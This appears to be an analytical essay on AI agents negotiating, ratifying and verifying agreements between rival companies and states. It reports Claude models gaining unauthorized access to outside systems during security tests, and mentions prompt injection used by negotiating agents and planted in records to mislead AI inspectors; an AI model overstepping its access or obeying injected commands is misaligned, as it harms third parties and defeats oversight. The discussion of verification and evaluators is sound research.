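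Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, this earned them more points overall. But friendly agents got a smaller share of the deals they reached, and dominant agents got a larger share. Another tactic that worked was prompt injection, in which an agent puts commands in its messages for the other agent to obey. A freight company or a government would have to assume that its rival's agent might try this.

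Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which principals choose their agents' temperaments strategically and destroy the gains from bargaining. A board has to accept a human negotiator's personality, but it can make its AI agent as stubborn as it likes.

Suppose again that the freight companies can divide the 6 that joint restraint is worth. Two flexible agents split it equally. A stubborn agent gets 4.2 against a flexible one, which gets 1.8. Two stubborn agents deadlock, and the companies race and get 1 each. Each board therefore does best by sending the opposite kind of agent from the one it expects its rival to send. When neither board knows the other's choice, the two kinds of agent do equally well only if each board picks a stubborn one 60 percent of the time. Both boards then send stubborn agents, and the talks fail, 36 percent of the time. Each company averages about 2.3,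 instead of the 3 it would get if both agents were flexible.

The boards could avoid this by agreeing on the division first, or by showing each other their agents' instructions. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to base their choices on each other's source code, which human negotiators cannot do. But an agent that verified its rival was flexible would still have an incentive to exploit that flexibility, so the boards would have to fix both sets of instructions before either agent read the other's.

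### Whether people cooperate more through agents

People may choose differently when they act through an agent than when they act themselves. In a collective-risk game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, everyone risks losing what they kept. *Delegation to Artificial Agents Fosters Prosocial Behaviors in the Collective Risk Dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) found that groups contributed more and reached the target more often when people delegated to an artificial agent that played for them. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

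One explanation is that the agent works as a commitment device. If another player looks selfish halfway through the game, a person who has already chosen an agent cannot stop paying. Delegating would not bind the freight boards in this way, because they could change their agents' instructions at any time. Cooperation is also easier in the game than between the freight companies. A player whose contribution decides whether the group reaches its target may have a selfish reason to pay, whereas a freight company gains by delegating, whatever its rival does.

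It is too early to conclude that delegation generally makes people more cooperative. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list the direction of the effect as an open research question.

### From games to firms and states

Reaching an agreement seems to be the easier part. The agents in CT-Bench accepted contracts 86 percent of the time, and the newer models in the catering study almost always did. But a catering deal is easy to accept when refusing means gaining nothing. A government that gives up a military advantage may lose an election or a war, and it may have good reasons to refuse that no points system captures.

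Better models will probably write more of the missing clauses and accept fewer bad deals, but there is less reason to expect them to keep more promises. In CoopEval, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games when there was no mechanism to encourage cooperation, while the newer models almost always defected. More capable agents seem to follow their incentives more closely, which makes good contracts more effective but also increases the harm that bad ones can do.

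The tests where contracts worked best also provide little evidence about detection. The software running CT-Bench tracks every chip and the software running CoopEval tracks every move, so the chance of catching a breach is effectively 1. None of these experiments shows whether agents would still sign or comply if an inspector caught only a quarter of breaches. Chips are also much easier to count than the decisions a board has really made for itself.

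The results with enforced contracts are a reasonable guide for companies under a working legal system, when an outsider can check the terms, such as payments or office hours. AI agents could plausibly make a pact worth signing that was once too expensive to negotiate. States are more like the customer and the caterer, who had nobody to appeal to. States do expect to meet again, and that expectation made the agents more honest, but it can deter cheating only if the other side finds out.

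## Keeping people the authors of what their AI proxies sign

Suppose the freight companies' AI proxies, the systems that negotiate and sign for them, settle a pact overnight. In the morning each board receives a 120,000-word text and a message from its proxy saying these are the best terms available. The message may be true, but boards that simply click to accept give up some of the control the pact was meant to protect.

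People can author an agreement without writing any of it, but they need to have set its aims, understand its terms, and be able to refuse it or leave it later. Any of these conditions can fail even while their proxy stays faithful.

### How a faithful proxy can take over

A board might tell its proxy to keep the directors in charge without losing too many customers. To bargain, the proxy needs to know how much revenue the directors would give up to decide one more contract themselves. The directors have never considered this, so the proxy estimates a figure from their past choices, mostly made under pressure from the race. Although the proxy is trying to serve the directors, it has set the goal that shapes every clause it negotiates.

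*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this on a public website where AI agents debate policy for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and uses them to write opinions when new topics come up. Opinions written from notes resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic itself, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 (1 is the maximum). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The model may have been substituting its own views for the users', but the comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews.

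People can misunderstand an agreement even when their AI proxy explains everything in it accurately. Suppose clause 14 lets software set prices in an emergency, and clause 212 counts any day with serious traffic delays as an emergency. A director who has read a fair summary of both may still be surprised when software sets prices two days a week.

The right to refuse can also become useless. If proxies handle all dealings between the companies for five years, the companies may have no staff who know how to manage without the pact. A proxy could then loyally advise the board against leaving. Refusal also requires attention. Habermolt's users could correct their agents at any time and received weekly emails inviting them to, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Many may have been satisfied, or may not have cared much about a website debate.

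A pact may weaken if people lose authorship of it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that coordination lasts only while the people involved accept it as legitimate; otherwise, they resist it or work around it. Dispatchers, for example, will have little patience with a rule that their own directors cannot explain.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

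Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, measured what people gain by handing a negotiation over. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade colored chips, which were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn one player proposed a swap, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Every group played three games with the same AI model in different roles:

- The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change.
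- The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

| AI's role | Group's gain over groups without AI | Players who preferred this role |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | 2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | 8.4 points | 19% |

The gains are in percentage points of the most a group could have earned. Groups without AI, from an earlier experiment, had earned about 54 percent of that maximum. Only the delegate's gain looked statistically significant, and it no longer did after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The remaining 21 percent of players wanted no AI.

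They attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it, and only about 30 percent changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because the other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers in adviser games (158) as in delegate games (160), and the offers in adviser games were nearly as good. The larger difference was in the offers people made unaided, which were better in delegate games, perhaps because skilled bargainers chose to play those games by hand. The adviser and coach were also at a disadvantage because waiting for the AI used up more than ten of the sixty seconds allowed for a turn.

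The game also left out the value of staying in control, which is what the freight boards care about most. The researchers set the players' aims by assigning values to the chips, so a player who gave up a little money to stay in control scored lower. A board that prefers an adviser to a delegate may therefore not be making a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise: a veto window, in which the AI acts unless its user objects within a set time. They note that users who feel they must check every action would lose much of the benefit, but Habermolt's experience suggests that most users would not check at all.

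### Letting people revise what AI drafts

People keep more authorship when they criticize a draft written by AI. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator that works this way, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Each member of a small group wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised statements, which the members also ranked.

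In 75 groups, members preferred the machine's first statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could earn a bonus for writing the better statement. Members chose the statement revised after criticism over the original about two times in three. As people moved toward a common position, the gap between the larger and smaller camps in a group widened by about eight percentage points, while people who only read one another's opinions did not move. The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36 percent, more than minorities' 29 percent share of the members. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the population, produced similar results.

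Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants never talk to one another. They supply opinions and rate drafts in private, and the machine does the rest. Habermas said the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce.

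Palomo Hernández's objection matters less for a freight board, whose directors can argue among themselves before they answer the mediator. A bigger limitation is that endorsing a paragraph about the voting age commits nobody to anything.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran a different experiment, with real money, in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In groups of three, 879 people discussed how to divide $7,200 in donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. Asking directors whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test of whether they are.

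### Agreeing without reading

Directors who have the final text in front of them may not read it. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement. In an experiment by the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 77.6 percent of participants accepted a privacy policy without opening it, according to York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022). Those who opened the terms of service spent an average of 81 seconds on them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* reports that 98 percent of participants missed clauses including one that required them to hand over their first-born child.

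Reading everything would take a long time. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, estimated that for 57 of 70 online services, reading the terms and policies would take an hour or more. Those of the Canadian company TELUS run to 123,049 words and would take 10.2 hours. The freight pact is about as long.

Shoppers have good reasons not to read the terms they accept, because they cannot change them and seldom lose much by accepting them. A board has more at stake and can pay lawyers, so it could reasonably spend ten hours on one pact. But easier bargaining will produce many more agreements, and the directors will have no more time to read them.

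### When software signs

A company generally cannot escape a contract by showing that nobody read it. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, part of a uniform law that nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind the people they buy things for. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template from the UN trade law commission, attributes a system's actions to whoever uses it and does not excuse users merely because the outcome was unexpected.

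In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to exchange coins at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the company that had profited sued and won in Singapore's courts. The programs had worked as their programmers intended, and the winning company's programmer had not known that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake.

The boards can protect themselves in advance, because UNCITRAL's text lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions. The freight companies could agree that no agreement their proxies reach binds either company until both boards ratify it.

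### How states approve treaties they have not read

States have long approved treaties that few of their legislators read, relying on controls before and after the talks. The European Union's member states give the European Commission a written mandate before it negotiates a trade agreement. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a treaty. British ministers must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, with an explanatory memorandum, and the House of Commons can vote to block ratification.

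A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, which exempts it from a particular clause. International law doesn't allow this if the treaty forbids it or the exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose. Reservations suit treaties with many members. In an agreement between two freight companies, exempting one from a clause changes the bargain, so the other company's board would have to approve it again.

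Ireland's votes on the EU's Lisbon Treaty show how the power to refuse an agreement can make up for understanding it poorly. Charlie McCreevy, Ireland's own European commissioner, admitted that he had not read the treaty from cover to cover. In June 2008, voters rejected it by 53 percent to 47, and the most common reason they gave was that they did not know enough about it. The other governments then gave guarantees about Irish taxes, neutrality and abortion law, and promised that Ireland would keep a commissioner. In October 2009, 67 percent voted yes. The refusal delayed Irish approval by 16 months and forced the governments to spell out what the treaty would not do. Critics complained, with some justice, that the governments had kept asking until they got the answer they wanted.

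### A ratification procedure for the freight pact

The companies could adapt these practices into five steps. The times below are rough guesses for a pact between two firms.

| Step | What it protects | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate before talks | Aims | 2 weeks |
| Summary by the rival's AI | Understanding | 3 days |
| Prediction test | Understanding | 1 week |
| Waiting period | Refusal | 30 days |
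| Right of exit | Refusal | None before signing, 3 months' notice to leave |

In the mandate, the directors list what the proxy must obtain, what it may trade away and in exchange for what, and what it may never concede. They should write a first draft before consulting the proxy, so that the aims are their own. They also have to keep the mandate secret, because a rival that sees it will know how far it can push them.

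The board's AI proxy might gloss over the drawbacks of a deal it has negotiated. The rival's AI could do the same when it summarizes the deal, so the companies need a rule that the rival can enforce only the duties its summary mentions. The rival then has a strong reason to mention all of them. A 2,000-word limit would stop it from copying out the whole pact, and if the duties do not fit, the proxies must simplify them. If both AI systems run on the same model, they may overlook the same problems, so a human lawyer should read the text too.

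For the prediction test, an arbitrator gives each director 20 cases from the company's records and asks for an unaided yes or no on whether the pact would let software decide each one. If the pass mark is 16, a director who guesses has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. One who judges 70 percent of such cases correctly has a 24 percent chance, and one who judges 90 percent correctly has a 96 percent chance. The rival should choose half of the cases, since it may know which clauses would surprise the board. For example, a case about an ordinary traffic jam would test whether directors understand the emergency clause. If most directors fail, the proxies have to simplify the text, which could add weeks.

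The waiting period gives lawyers and staff time to find problems and directors time to change their minds. The drivers could also object, though they would still have no vote.

A long enough notice period removes most of the apparent conflict between a right of exit and a commitment device. If the rival has time to prepare its own software during the notice period, the company that leaves never earns the 4 that a lone delegator gets in the freight table. It goes straight from the pact's 3 to the race's 1, so it will leave only if the pact has become worse for it than racing. If the rival needs three months to prepare and the notice period is only one, the company that leaves first earns 4 for two months. For exit to be a real option, each company must also keep paying employees who can run the business without the pact, for as long as the pact lasts.

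### What the delay costs

The four steps before signing take nearly eight weeks, while a board that trusts its proxy can sign overnight. If the payoffs in the table are monthly, each company loses about 3.5 by racing for those eight weeks instead of restraining. A five-year pact is worth 120 to each, so the delay loses about 3 percent of the gain. That loss is reasonable for a lasting agreement, but far too large for terms that change every month. The boards could reserve the full procedure for changes in who decides, and let the proxies settle other matters within the mandate. Repeating the prediction test every year would help reveal whether small changes had added up to a large one.

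Delay hurts the weaker company more. If it is losing customers during the talks, it will want to sign sooner, and the stronger company can use the procedure to wear it down. Both companies could agree to delegate nothing further while they deliberate, much as states sometimes apply a treaty provisionally before ratifying it. But temporary arrangements can last. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade took effect provisionally in 1948 and governed world trade on that basis for 47 years.

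Needing ratification can also strengthen a negotiator's position. The political scientist Robert Putnam pointed out in 1988 that a government that needs approval at home can credibly refuse terms its legislature would reject. A freight company's proxy could likewise refuse a complicated clause because the company's directors would fail the test.

This advantage disappears if the rival has somebody else to deal with. A third freight company may be willing to sign overnight, and the careful board may be left out. Boards would skip ratification to keep up, as the directors in Critch's story gave up their meetings. The companies could prevent this by making ratification a condition for joining any pact among them. They would have to negotiate that condition first, at human speed, while each was still tempted to move faster.

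### Lawyers and diplomats

Defenders of faster agreement can reply that people already depend on lawyers and diplomats whom they cannot fully check. Few executives read every page of a merger agreement before signing it, and nobody thinks this puts their lawyers in control of the company. This is a good argument against requiring directors to read the whole pact.

AI proxies are in some ways even easier to check than human ones. A board can ask its AI proxy the same question a hundred times, or have it negotiate a hundred practice deals before trusting it with a real one, which no diplomat would put up with.

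But a client can sue a lawyer for negligence, and can take a contract to a second lawyer with different training, whereas two AI proxies may be copies of one model with the same blind spots. Human negotiators also work slowly enough for their clients to ask questions along the way. Even when governments trust their diplomats, they write mandates for them, and parliaments keep the power to reject the agreement.

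## Verifying that the parties comply

Once both boards have ratified the pact, each has to check whether the other is keeping it. What an inspector should look for depends on what the pact limits. The amount of AI a party builds or runs leaves physical traces in chips, power use and data centers. There are fewer traces of who makes its decisions, because that depends on how its people work. Much of the technical research on verification is about computing rather than the decisions at issue in a race to delegate.

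### Accounting for computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working for months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using this fact to check agreements between rival states. Their inspector accounts for large-scale computing much as an auditor accounts for cash, by confirming four claims:

1. The party produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it describes.
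2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rule requires.
3. The party has declared everything that its known data centers do.
4. It has no hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips.

A party that cheats will do so in whichever way the inspector is least likely to detect. If the inspector would expose 90 percent of false statements about declared models but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, the party will hide a data center, and its chance of being caught is 20 percent.

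The search for hidden data centers can start with a chip registry. Manufacturers record who buys each high-end chip, owners report every resale, and inspectors visit data centers to check the chips there against the registry. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so newly made chips are fairly easy to count.

An inspector can check what the chips are doing by repeating some of the work. The developer keeps its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The inspector picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training from the earlier copy and checks that the result matches the later one. Chips do not always produce identical results, so the inspector has to know how large a difference can occur without cheating.

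Power meters can show whether a data center has declared all its computing. Suppose its power use over 90 days implies 720,000 chip-days of computing, but the declared work accounts for only 540,000. The remaining 180,000 would keep 2,000 chips busy for the whole period. But if the estimate can be off by 5 percent, 36,000 chip-days could go unnoticed, enough to keep 400 chips busy for the same 90 days.

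Network monitoring uses devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. With hardware attestation, the chip records which program it loaded and signs that record with a built-in key, so an outsider can confirm what ran without seeing the data.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and site visits | Missing chips, undeclared data centers | Chip makers' help and a count of chips already sold | Simple technology, but shows little about what the chips do |
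| Rerunning samples | False accounts of how a model was trained | Computers that both sides trust, and tests for forged records | Unsolved technical problems |
| Power meters | Computing that nobody declared | Sensors and good estimates of how much power each task uses | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
| Network monitoring | Work that differs from the declaration | Devices that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need new hardware |
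| Hardware attestation | Which program a chip ran | Secure chips from trusted suppliers | Basic versions are common, but not yet secure enough |

Baker and colleagues add three sources of human evidence: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They group all these methods into six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of catching a breach, six fully independent layers would have an 88 percent chance of catching it. But if each also had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a compliant party, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26 percent. With the freight payoffs, moving from one layer to six cuts the necessary penalty from 4 to 1.6, but raises a compliant company's expected loss due to false accusations from 0.2 to 0.4. Inspectors should therefore confirm an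 alarm with a second method before anyone acts on it.

These methods could plausibly support a treaty on building AI, but not yet. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the technical layers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed system. The right quantity to measure is also uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for danger, because researchers understand AI safety too poorly to write a more direct rule.

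The freight companies are far below the scale these methods cover, since a company that rents software to quote prices needs very few chips. Baker and colleagues deliberately focus on thousands of chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else, though they think attestation and network monitoring might work at smaller scales. But even a perfect record of what the software computed would not show whether a director considered its recommendation at all.

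### Sampling a decision log

An inspector checking a company's decisions can start with a log that records, for each one, the options, the software's recommendation, the person who decided and any changes that person made. The inspector can check a random sample instead of reading the whole log. If 2 percent of decisions break the rule, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one breach, because the chance that all 150 are clean is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent. These odds are nearly the same whether the company made 10,000 decisions or a million.

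Detecting rarer breaches requires larger samples. If only 0.2 percent of decisions break the rule, an inspector who reads 150 entries has a 26 percent chance of finding a breach, and she needs to read about 1,500 to get back to 95 percent. She also has to recognize the breaches she reads. If 2 percent of decisions break the rule but she recognizes only half of the breaches, she has a 78 percent chance of finding one in 150 entries.

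All these figures assume a complete log. Suppose a company made 10,000 decisions, 200 of them in breach, but 180 of the breaches never entered the log. The inspector then samples from 9,820 entries that include only 20 breaches, and her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 150 falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. If all 200 are missing, she will find no breaches even if she reads every entry.

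To test whether the log is complete, the inspector can start with evidence the company does not control, such as customers' copies of contracts, and look for each item in the log. If 2 percent of the contracts are missing from the log, checking 150 gives the same 95 percent chance of finding a gap. Invented customers, like the test applicants at the bank, also help because the inspector knows which requests should appear. But some decisions, such as software's decision not to bid for a contract, leave no evidence outside the company.

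An agreement could count any unexplained gap in a company's records as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. Such a rule would discourage companies from losing records on purpose but would also punish honest mistakes.

Honest mistakes are likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one while searching its own records and disclosing what it found. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August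 while gathering files for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### What staff can tell an inspector

An inspector can ask a company's employees who really makes its decisions, but they may sincerely give the wrong answer. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for drawing on a staff survey about model use when it assessed the risks of automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A freight director may similarly misjudge how much she relies on software, so an inspector would do better to ask her about the last recommendation she overruled and then look for it in the log.

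Whistleblower programs need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 64 percent if 50 people know, but only 10 percent if five do.

Delegation to AI leaves fewer such witnesses, and intent alignment makes the problem worse because an aligned system will keep quiet if told to, whereas a dispatcher may object to helping her employer cheat. The parties could require every system the pact covers to answer inspectors truthfully, but they would then have to verify that each company had installed such a system and left it unaltered.

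Staff who are willing to talk may fear losing their jobs. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that leading AI companies have sometimes suppressed whistleblowers. Suppose one of the freight companies fires a dispatcher who spoke to an inspector. The company says she gave away customers' prices that had nothing to do with the pact, and she says it is punishing her for reporting a breach. Outsiders may not be able to tell who is right, because the company can call the evidence confidential.

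Even if the company is right, her colleagues may become more cautious, because they have learned that an employee can lose her job for misjudging what she may tell an inspector. A pact could reduce this risk by listing what staff may share and by letting someone other than the employer decide whether an employee went too far.

### Evaluators inside the company

An inspector who works inside a company can see more than one who relies on documents the company provides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such inspectors as the first part of a plan to slow AI development. These embedded evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei called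 this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to bank supervision, where government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It acknowledged that there were not yet standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or a settled way to fund them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings,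 but it can remove material in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. It has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation.

METR's recent reviews show what deeper access can add. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public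 evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

METR went further in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

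In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate review of the report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A rival relying on the public version would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

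Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report but thought Congress should demand the full version. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

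A pact between rival companies can still work when evidence is redacted. Each company has to convince the other, not the public, and the other may accept an evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence, but only if it trusts that the evaluator is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it has social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay was written in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of Anthropic's own progress. That disagreement is evidence against the idea that METR is too close to the company to criticize it.

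His point about authority has held up better. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A pact might well limit that division, and refusing the check could then count as a breach. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that METR might lose future access if it criticized redactions. Evaluators would be easier to trust if both rivals paid them and neither could dismiss them alone.

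Embedded evaluators could also work inside a freight company, where they could attend board meetings, see whether directors argue about the software's recommendations, and examine the whole system rather than only the model. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warns that evaluators who test a model alone may miss the effects of the software around it. In a freight company, that software may determine whether a person sees a recommendation.

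This approach does not scale to everyone who might join a race to delegate. If each inspection took as much work as METR's, checking 100,000 organizations once a year would require about 53,000 full-time inspectors.

### AI inspectors that report only compliance

AI could do much of this reading. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But Claude was reviewing Claude models' conduct for the company that makes them, and a rival would want a more independent inspector.

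The freight companies could verify compliance using the trusted intermediary that Forethought proposes. They would place an AI model on a sealed computer that neither controls alone. Each company would load its decision log, contracts and invoices in encrypted form, and the computer would decrypt them only for the model. The model would compare the records with the pact and report that the company complied, that it did not, or that the evidence is unclear. The computer would then erase everything else. Because the model reads every entry, it could find breaches too rare to turn up in a sample of 150, but it would still miss decisions that were never recorded.

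Even one-word answers can leak secrets if the questions are unrestricted. Twenty yes-or-no questions can identify one price out of a million. The companies should therefore agree on the questions when they sign the pact and change them only by mutual consent.

Both companies, and whoever imposes penalties based on the inspector's answers, would have to trust that it is accurate, neutral and discreet. Neither company should have to take the supplier's word for any of this, and they can test much of it together. Each secretly writes 150 sets of records that contain a breach, along with others that are clean. If the inspector catches all 300 breaches, the companies can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 breaches of the same kind. The clean records show how often it makes false accusations. The companies then take a digital fingerprint of the model and confirm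 before each inspection that the same version is running.

Joint tests cannot find every flaw. Somebody might have built the inspector to overlook certain records, which the tests would reveal only by luck. The companies could use two inspectors from different suppliers and have a human auditor review any case where the two disagree. If each inspector missed 5 percent of breaches independently, both would miss one in 400. But models trained on similar data probably miss many of the same breaches, so the real figure would be higher. Records could also contain instructions meant to mislead the inspector, like the prompt injection that helped some negotiating agents, so the companies should include such instructions in their tests.

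Two companies could have a respected auditing firm look after the sealed computer. Rival states might not accept any such firm, and each would worry that the other had tampered with the computer's chips. Before they could trust an AI inspector's report on who makes military decisions, they would need hardware that can prove which program it is running, which Baker and colleagues still list as an unsolved problem.

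## Handing enforcement and adjudication to AI

A good inspector can catch a breach, but someone still has to impose the penalty. The freight companies can go to court, but rival states have no court that can compel them. AI enforcement appeals to these states because neither has to accept the other's judges and both could examine the AI before giving it any power.

### Programs that read each other

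The theory begins with Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. Instead of choosing whether to restrain or delegate, each freight company writes a program that will choose for it and submits the program to a shared computer. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both companies submit this one:

> If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, delegate.

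The texts match, so both companies restrain and earn 3 each. If the first company submits a different program to try to earn the lone delegator's 4, the texts no longer match. The second company's program then delegates, and the first company gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by changing its program, even though they meet only once and no one imposes fines.

Joint delegation also remains stable, because if one company submits "always delegate", the other can do no better than to delegate too. Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself, which is 1 here. In one such outcome, the second company always restrains and the first delegates two times in three, so the first averages about 3.7 and the second averages 1. The companies therefore still have to agree on which outcome their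 programs will enforce.

Conditional promises can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each promise depend on the rival's promise, not on what the rival actually does.

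In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who never cooperates, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Like a conditional AI system that never misjudges its rival, a flexible lawyer never does worse than a tough one. A freight board would therefore risk nothing by choosing the flexible lawyer over the tough one, and it could still hire neither. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea to secrets. A company's program could reveal how good its AI is only to a rival program that is committed to a fair deal, which would remove one reason to bluff.

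Requiring the two programs to have identical text is impractical because, as Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), if one company wrote its program in C++ and the other in Python, the two would delegate against each other. Critch's programs search for a mathematical proof that the rival will show restraint, and delegate if they find none within a set length. Critch showed that with a long enough search, two such programs both find the proof and show restraint, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked results of this kind by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

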